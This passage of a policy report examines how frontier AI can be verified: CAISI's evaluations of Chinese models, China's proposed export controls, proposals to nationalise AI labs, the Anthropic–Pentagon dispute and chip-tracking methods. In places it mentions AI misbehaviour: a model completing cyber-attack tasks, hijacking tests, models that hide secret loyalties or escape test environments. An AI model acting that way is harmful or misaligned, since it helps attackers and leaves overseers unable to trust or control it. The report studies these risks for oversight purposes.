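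The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, explains its method in more detail. CAISI ran the model itself, on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results, to make sure it had set the model up properly. To combine nine benchmarks into one measure, it treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* gets a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success is

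p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On a public science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 44% and 78%. Models can score misleadingly well on public questions that ended up in their training data, and developers can choose which scores to advertise. CAISI says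 it chose its tests before it saw the results.

Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working cyber attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber skills, agent security or safeguards, so a foreign government gave the public information that the developer had not.

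### Can a rival government be a fair judge?

The US government wants American companies to beat the Chinese companies whose models CAISI tested. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that CAISI chose its tests to support this conclusion.

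Some of CAISI's findings count against that suspicion because they did not help Washington's case. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek cost more to use than comparable American models, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the American model it was compared with on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

A fairer complaint is that CAISI's GLM-5.2 safeguard tests ran the American models with their companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is useful to a business that plans to run the weights itself, but it cannot show that Z.ai's own customers are less protected than OpenAI's.

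The two governments also test models' political content, with opposite aims. The CAC wants models to uphold socialist values, while CAISI counts how often they repeat Communist Party narratives. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

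No outside team appears to have repeated CAISI's tests in full. The weights and several of the benchmarks are public, so anyone could rerun part of the work, but PortBench and the main hijacking and safeguard tests are private. CAISI has good reason to keep them out of training data, but keeping them private also prevents Chinese experts from checking the questions that make their models look worst.

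Other evaluations partly support CAISI's findings. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), published six months before CAISI's first report, researchers at Beihang University, the Chinese security company 360 and two other institutions found significant safety weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The paper covered harmful content such as discrimination, so it does not confirm CAISI's hijacking figures. Concordia's public comparison of 47 frontier models and the American group FAR.AI's jailbreak tests both rank OpenAI and Anthropic safest. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the difference between China and the rest of the American industry is much less clear.

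In July Britain joined one of the evaluations. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's newest model a few days before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes could run only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark.

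Having a British institute as co-author makes deliberate American bias less likely, but the two institutes worked together, so this was not an independent replication. The timing is also awkward for Washington, because both July reports came out after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. That instruction evidently applied less strictly to foreign models than to American ones.

### Beijing may narrow the route

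On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

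The draft controls would not apply to weights that are already public, so testers can keep working on those. The ministries promise an "automatic" licence for new open models. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects open releases mostly to continue but notes that there is no procedure yet for issuing such licences for technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He argues that the government could later use the system to delay or block a release. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the draft is under discussion.

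The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI that is very good at cyber attacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. The ban has a sound safety argument, because criminals could also use such models. But foreign verifiers would most want to examine these same models, and without an exception for testers, only the Chinese government and the developer could assess them.

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by November, Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of their new models. It links these changes to the proposed ban, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. In July, leaders of Chinese laboratories had told the Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models (*Reporting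 Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

Foreigners could still use a closed Chinese model over the internet without a licence. A tester could see that the model refuses to write an attack, but might not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter is hiding it. The company could also change the model between tests or cut the tester off. Verifying closed Chinese models would start to depend on permission, much as it does for American ones.

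### Fast, binding checks with nobody to contradict them

China's regulators can act quickly. In 2023 the government kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months while it wrote standards. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. The authorities soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand a user and delete important data. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China speak to AI companies every week and sometimes every day, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The European Commission, by contrast, had yet to use its new powers to restrict a frontier model.

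Speed helps only if officials are right, and China makes it difficult to find out when they are wrong. The Communist Party controls the regulator, the press and the courts. The state also invests in AI and buys it, which gives it several reasons to protect a successful company. China has few independent safety organisations like those in America, and most comparable work takes place in universities, where researchers' careers depend on their institutions. When the podcast's host asked one professor about *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario in which AI goes badly, the professor said it was "too political".

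Chinese researchers contradict Chinese companies, within limits. The Beihang team criticised DeepSeek at the height of its fame, and Concordia publishes unflattering comparisons in Chinese. It is much harder to find anyone in China publicly arguing that the CAC approved a dangerous service or hid an incident. The table applies the same five conditions to both countries.

| Condition | China | United States |
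|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials can demand information and hold up a launch; outsiders can download many models | Official review is voluntary on paper; outsiders mostly need the developer's consent |
| Competence | Able state-backed laboratories, but a filing standard that largely omits severe dangers | Strong cyber expertise at the NSA, but CAISI is short of money and has no permanent head |
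| Independence | Regulator, official testers and courts all answer to the party | Agencies answer to a president who wants American companies to win; GAO answers to Congress |
| Freedom to report | Researchers can criticise companies; CAICT hides most names | CAISI went quiet on American models; private groups and the press can still publish |
| Consequences | The CAC can keep a service off the market | The government has used export law to do so, without a published standard |

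China does better than the United States at imposing consequences and publishes more of the standard it applies. Its open models have also given foreign testers better access than many closed American ones. The American government has been secretive about its reviews, but Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for its shutdown, Protect Democracy sued for the framework, and former officials told reporters what was happening inside CAISI. None of them got everything they wanted, but they gave outsiders evidence against the government's account. A Chinese company or researcher who tried the same would take a far greater risk.

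Open weights let a foreign laboratory discover that a model is dangerous, but only someone inside China can reveal that the developer knew beforehand or that officials ignored a warning. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group with members from both countries, proposes turning safety goals into specific claims that each side could check. For claims about training and incidents, Beijing would have to let verifiers see records that it does not share now.

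## Would a government-run AI project be easier or harder to check?

A government that ran an AI project would hold the training records and incident logs that outsiders now struggle to get. It could open them to a verifier or classify them. People use "nationalising" AI to mean very different arrangements, some of which would be much easier to check than others.

### What people mean by nationalisation

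The plainest meaning of "government-run" is full public ownership. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should turn the two companies into public laboratories if they fail financially. Congress would oversee the research, as it does at the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or power utilities. The models would be open, and the laboratories would aim at useful products instead of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Such a laboratory would be fairly easy to check, because openness would be part of its purpose.

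A classified national project would also put the state in charge, but it would restrict outside access. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who made the case in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a prediction that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether people like it or not. He expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site, rather than a military seizure of the laboratories. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

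Aschenbrenner prefers a government-run project to private development for several reasons. He thinks no company can keep Chinese spies from stealing its models without help from American intelligence agencies. He does not want chief executives to control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also expects competition to stop companies from slowing down when a safety test goes badly. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle the danger competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

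*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a stronger security argument, asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. That aim should worry verifiers, because a project meant to win a race has a strong reason not to stop when a system fails a test.

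Governments can also take control gradually, through contracts, security rules and export law, while the companies stay private. This is often called soft nationalisation, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that it is already happening in the United States. It predicts that officials will first demand information about models and data centres, then set conditions on releases, and later bring the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. An outright takeover would come only after a crisis or if everything else failed, because it would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. The voluntary reviews and the June directive fit this pattern.

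The boundary between gradual control and a national project is blurry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president direct the supply of materials and services needed for defence. A president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the state would have the only frontier project. Lawyers dispute whether the Act could be used this way without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

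Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also suggests sharing the project with allies through a public-private partnership led by the United States, and argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. Allied staff inside the project could notice a fault that American officials preferred to ignore. But they would need a guaranteed right to see the evidence, since Washington showed in September that it was willing to ask companies to keep new models from Britain.

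### What one project would make easier

A verifier in the United States now has to deal with about five frontier developers, each with its own records, lawyers and security rules. A single government project would have one set of records and far fewer sites to visit. It could also let testers see more. Companies worry that each additional outsider might leak a secret, whereas a government facility could vet testers and have them work on site. Cleared testers could also see secret intelligence about the threats.

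Ending the commercial race at home would make it easier to act on a bad safety test result. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious rival got ahead. A single project could apply one set of limits and stop when a model crossed them, without losing customers to a competitor. It would still have a foreign rival, though, and fear of losing to China could make officials as impatient as executives competing with Google.

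An American government project would also face inspectors that private companies do not. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could demand its records, issue subpoenas and take reports from whistleblowers. The law requires the defence secretary to send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and to publish them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. The Government Accountability Office could also examine the project.

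Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either body has enough technical expertise. She suggests a special inspector general for AI, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, and a civilian board of AI safety experts with a legal power to stop work. The technical team would have to bring the board a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, at several points:

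1. before the main training run starts;
2. after that run, before further training to improve the model or add safeguards;
3. before staff use the model inside the project;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but the longer the halt lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. These checks would also cover internal use of the models. They would be hard to pass, since nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point, so a government adopting her plan would have to be willing to let China catch up during the pause.

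A single project could also help a government keep promises to other countries. If Washington agreed to limit the size of training runs, it would have to make several companies comply and find out if one of them cheated. A government in charge of the only project could promise to limit its own training runs and let inspectors in. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, develop the tools for checking such an agreement. Because these tools are less sensitive than the models, the team could work outside the project's tightest security and collaborate with foreign experts. The government would still have to convince other countries that there was no second, hidden project.

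### What the same project could hide

The people who build a model and the people who judge it would work for the same government. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings even though the models it tests belong to private companies, so it seems unlikely to be more open about a model from the president's own programme. A safety board could help, but its members would depend on the project for their evidence, and a determined president might ignore or replace them.

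The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for outside checks on a government-run AI project. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the wartime government kept it secret from Congress and even from the vice president, and he proposes that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders to avoid a repeat. Scientists who objected to using the bomb on Japan had a limited channel through four physicists who advised the committee that made recommendations to the president, but the four were not full members and their advice was not binding. The Franck Report and the Szilard petition set out the dissenters' objections but did not change the decision.

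Secrecy law would make it risky for staff to report concerns outside the project. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this is hard to prove for AI, where experts disagree on how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. It is also unclear whether the law protects federal employees who use an agency's internal dissent channel. She discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This would help a worried engineer reach an inspector or a congressional committee, but would not allow them to tell the public.

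The law could also apply to researchers who had never joined the project. Under American nuclear law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, wherever that person works. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A comparable law for AI could prevent a university team from publishing a dangerous flaw it had found on its own.

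Courts and journalists would also have less information. Protect Democracy could not obtain any of the White House's review framework, which governs private products. A request for the safety tests of a classified state project would almost certainly be even less likely to succeed.

### One Western project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought compared a single merged project with several separate ones, looking at racing, security and the concentration of power. Its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power, but it describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

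Forethought expects merging AI projects to reduce racing between Western developers but possibly increase it between the United States and China. Pooling American computing power might give the country a longer lead and therefore more time to stop and test, but China might respond by pooling its own. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, which leads companies to examine each other's products and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

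The security argument is less clear than Aschenbrenner makes it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead help several companies improve their security, or require them to do so.

Forethought's point about power matters most for verification. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose one another's malpractice, but a single project would have no domestic rivals. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, hidden behaviour that makes a model serve one person or group, which fewer people outside the project would be able to recognise. Congress could write safeguards into the project's founding law, but a later government could quietly drop them because the project would not depend on them to survive, as a company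 depends on its customers.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what rivals can see. Suppose one of five developers hides a serious fault, and each of its four competitors independently has a 20% chance of finding and exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.80<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.59

If four rival developers each had an independent 20% chance of catching a fault in another developer's system, together they would catch about 59% of such faults. An inspectorate inside a single government project would have to match that rate to make up for the missing rivals. But competitors usually see only the finished product, which makes faults in internal records harder for them to catch. If each has a 5% chance, the combined figure is about 19%, and a competent inspector with access to everything could easily beat it. The case for a single project is therefore strongest for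 faults that appear only in internal records, provided that the inspector is free to report them. Rivals do better with faults that show up in a product anyone can buy.

The Fable 5 episode is one example of a company checking another. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud business alerted American officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. The warning may have been exaggerated, as Anthropic maintains, but it came from a separate company with the expertise to recognise a problem. In Aschenbrenner's joint venture, the cloud providers would be partners in the project.

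### The Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs

The United States once put one agency in charge of both a powerful technology and its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 it also made the Commission responsible for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for licensing those stations as safe.

The arrangement had some of the advantages that supporters of a national AI project hope for. The Commission knew the technology well and held most of the records. Congress had a joint committee with access to nuclear secrets and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed". But the committee became one of nuclear power's keenest supporters, so it offered little criticism despite its access. Legislative oversight works poorly when the legislators who can see the evidence are also the most committed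 to the programme.

The Commission's two jobs also conflicted. In the mid-1960s, one of its laboratories updated an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. The new estimates were worse, and the Commission did not publish them. They became public only in 1973, when the country already had dozens of reactors running or under construction. A private developer might have withheld the study too, but a separate regulator could have asked for it.

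By 1974 even many supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation should be separate. The Energy Reorganization Act of that year abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and safety of civilian reactors, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production.

The split gave civilian reactors a regulator that did not build or promote them and could make binding rules. The NRC also uses standards that outsiders can examine. Hastings-Woodhouse cites its requirement that a reactor design's expected rate of large core meltdowns be below one in 10,000 years. For 100 such reactors, that means fewer than one expected meltdown per century. Critics can argue that this figure is too high or badly estimated. Nobody has an equivalent number for the risk that a frontier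 model escapes human control.

The NRC inherited many of the old Commission's staff, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the promotional attitude had survived the change of name and duties.

The more serious gap was in weapons production, which the new regulator mostly did not cover. The agency that made the bombs went on judging the safety of its own factories. The Energy Department's Hanford plant in Washington state sent large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s, but families living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the department released the records after pressure from local people and journalists.

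In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at defense nuclear sites. This gave the most secret part of the nuclear programme an outside examiner, decades after the civilian part had licences and rules. The Energy Department has to let the board in and answer its recommendations, but it does not have to accept them.

Splitting an AI agency in the same way would be harder. A power station and a bomb factory are separate buildings, so Congress could assign them to different authorities, but the same frontier model can help a customer write software and help the NSA search for weaknesses in a foreign network. If the military use makes the whole model secret, a civilian regulator can no longer examine the commercial product either. The White House has so far moved away from the 1974 principle, since the Super Intelligence Force both promotes American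 leadership in AI and follows up on the companies' safety audits.

### European law stops at defence

Europe's AI law is the broadest, but it would do little to help verifiers check a government's own military project. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, powers that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts with the secret American threshold, but it could not use them on a project wholly outside the Act.

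The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian use, the Act still applies to the civilian side, and a military system comes under the Act once it moves to civilian use. The Act is less clear about the general-purpose model underneath, because the exemption refers to AI systems and not to models. A government that kept its best model only for its own agencies would be the hardest for the AI Office to reach.

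The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a separate AI convention for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. The convention provides no inspectors to check whether they do.

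Some exemption is reasonable, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states and a government would be reluctant to show its cyber weapons to officials in Brussels. But the need for secrecy does not explain why neither text requires an independent national examiner in place of the European one. A security-cleared inspector answering to a parliament could check a classified project without revealing its contents to foreign governments. Without such an inspector, a country could free a troubled AI programme from outside safety checks by moving it into its defence ministry.

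### What the Pentagon could do to Anthropic's safeguards

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure a state can apply to an AI company without owning it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a later court petition in which the company says it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions on the department's use. If that is accurate, the department had used its bargaining power as a customer to remove most of the limits before the government punished the company.

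The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the evidence for these actions "slim" and ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

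The Pentagon had also applied the label under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could fairly fear that the company would stop the model from doing military work. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government.

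The government has a serious argument that a commander cannot rely on a tool its supplier might alter in the middle of a war, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide which lawful operations go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But if nobody can predict what a model will do, there is also reason to test it more and be careful about connecting it to weapons, and removing the supplier that asked for limits does not make the next supplier's model easier to predict.

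The case was still open in late November. On 18 November, the administration asked the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured presidents.

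If the September ruling stands, other developers will know that they can lose the Pentagon's business over a safeguard it dislikes. They may keep the safeguard in the public version of a model and remove it from the military one. A verifier who tests only the public version would then learn little about the military one. RUSI adds that a company carrying such a label has little power to refuse the government's "voluntary" requests for early access to its models.

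Still, Anthropic was able to refuse and sue the government, which is how outsiders learned what the Pentagon had asked for and how weak some of its evidence was. In a state-owned project, an official could remove the same two limits with an internal order. Engineers who objected would have no company to sue on their behalf, and the order would probably be classified.

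## Does national control of chips and data centres make AI development verifiable?

Even a classified AI project needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder for a government to hide than an internal order. Most proposals for checking AI across borders therefore start with compute. Chips have a physical location, whereas anyone can copy a program or data set in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls compute one of the most promising places to check what frontier developers do, because they cannot work without it. A verifier could track where the chips go, or governments could have chip makers redesign them to help with verification.

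National control helps make AI development verifiable because a government can order its companies to register every advanced chip, keep logs and open their data centres. But in an international agreement, other countries want to check that same government, so its records give them little assurance until someone else can test them.

The number of AI chips is easier to establish than most facts about AI because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that verifiers track chips from this supply chain onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres later. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which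 believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone.

Large data centres also use a lot of power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 60,000 American homes. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power sources are visible. Once a verifier has identified the data centres, an agreement could require them to produce logs of their work.

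### How long a large training run takes

The compute that goes into training a model depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in several American proposals, on chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need

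10<sup>26</sup> / (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days.

With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

A verifier who does not know the utilisation can assume 100% to be cautious. The 10,000 chips would then need at least 116 days, so an inspector who came every three months would visit at least once during the run. With 100,000 chips the run could take under 12 days and quarterly visits could easily miss it, so a site that large needs continuous monitoring. An agreement would also have to state which kind of arithmetic it counts, because chips do less precise calculations faster.

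Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's job down into four questions:

- Did the declared models really come from the declared training?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require?
- Can the operators of known data centres account for everything their chips did?
- Does anybody have a hidden data centre, or a large hidden collection of chips?

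The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. It concerns the use of thousands of chips for months at a time and does not cover small users.

### Watching from outside

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much they require of the suspected country. National technical means, such as satellites and intelligence, need little or no help from it. Other methods need its permission to enter, and the rest depend on rules about the hardware.

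Satellites and intelligence services are available now, and they are the main way to look for sites that a state has not declared. It is less clear how small a site they can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, but says that this comes from a single analysis of open sources. One such analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. The paper also says that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A site with 10,000 H100s would need most of a year to complete a training run of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

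Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods. They give more weight to national intelligence, because a state may be able to gather it without anyone's cooperation. A government can use intelligence to learn whether a rival is cheating, but other countries find it hard to check. If the United States said that an intercepted message proved China had a secret data centre, Brazil would have to trust the claim, since the United States would be reluctant to reveal how it got the message.

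### Going inside

Inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account published in March 2026, describes visits in which inspectors count the chips, check them for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras to show whether the declared chips are moved. These visits need no new technology, but a state must admit foreigners to some of its most valuable buildings, which is why Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will throughout.

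People who work on AI are another source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and ready to use, and both could help with all four questions. A worker might know of a hidden site that no inspector had thought to look for. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and the state, which can threaten its own citizens. The paper discusses ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression and suggests that they report privately and only on narrow matters. Baker and colleagues are wary of lie detection technology because governments could abuse it.

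### What a register of chips adds

A chip register lists each advanced chip in a country, with its owner and location. An inspector can pick entries at random and check them. Without a register, the inspector can't draw a random sample and sees only what the host chooses to show.

Suppose a state has declared a million chips and is misusing 1% of them. If *p* is the share it is misusing and an inspector makes *n* random checks, the chance of finding at least one case is

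1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

for 300 checks. The misused 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 290 days, and 300 checks would very probably reveal it. The result would be almost the same for a country with ten million chips, because it depends on the share that the state misuses and hardly at all on the total.

Smaller violations are much harder to find. If the state misuses one chip in a thousand, 300 checks have only about a 26% chance of finding a case, and it takes about 3,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises misuse, which requires examining what the chip has been doing as well as confirming that it is there. The checks must also be random, because checking 300 chips in just three buildings gives much less information about the country than checking 300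 chosen at random nationwide.

The inspector samples only chips on the register, so no number of checks can reveal undeclared ones. If the same state had another 100,000 chips at an unreported site, it could use them to finish the run in 29 days and still pass every inspection.

A verifier needs figures from outside the register to find the gap. Suppose chip makers report that they shipped 1.2 million chips to a country that has registered one million. The verifier can ask the government to account for the missing 200,000, some of which will have broken down or left the country. This works best when the chip maker does not answer to that government. American officials can require Nvidia to say how many chips it shipped to Malaysia, but they cannot require the same of Huawei, which makes AI chips in China for Chinese customers. A count of Chinese compute would therefore need factory records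 from China too.

### Location checks

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing goes faster, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be further away than

300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may simply have been busy.

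*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It rates them on accuracy, security, how easily the check can be repeated and whether others can verify the result. The highest-rated option combines signals from a central system with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. According to the report, this system would give investigators leads and make smuggling harder, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. The report also says that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

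CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, because a chip company that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest. For an agreement between rival states, that third party would also have to be independent of the government that certified it.

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore separate checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what. They look for methods that would take about a year to put in place, which they say could later help monitor international agreements. Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July, shows why the user matters. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who says that according to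 the White House, Moonshot trained it on servers in Thailand. If so, even a complete register of the chips in China would not have included the ones used to train Kimi K3.

### Six layers, several of them unbuilt

Location checks show only where a chip is. To learn what it has been doing, a verifier needs evidence from the chip, from equipment around it or from people. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of such evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if a state built it fully, so the others would still work if one had a weakness.

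| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
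| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers check that the declared work adds up | The sensors, secure enclosures and trusted computers all need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people may lie successfully |
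| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from human sources, computers and communications | Hard for third parties to verify |

The last three could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues do not expect the first three to withstand a determined state without substantial research. They propose funding this research, running pilot schemes and paying experts to attack the designs. Operators could add some versions of the network taps and sensors to their existing hardware, which is a practical advantage over new chips.

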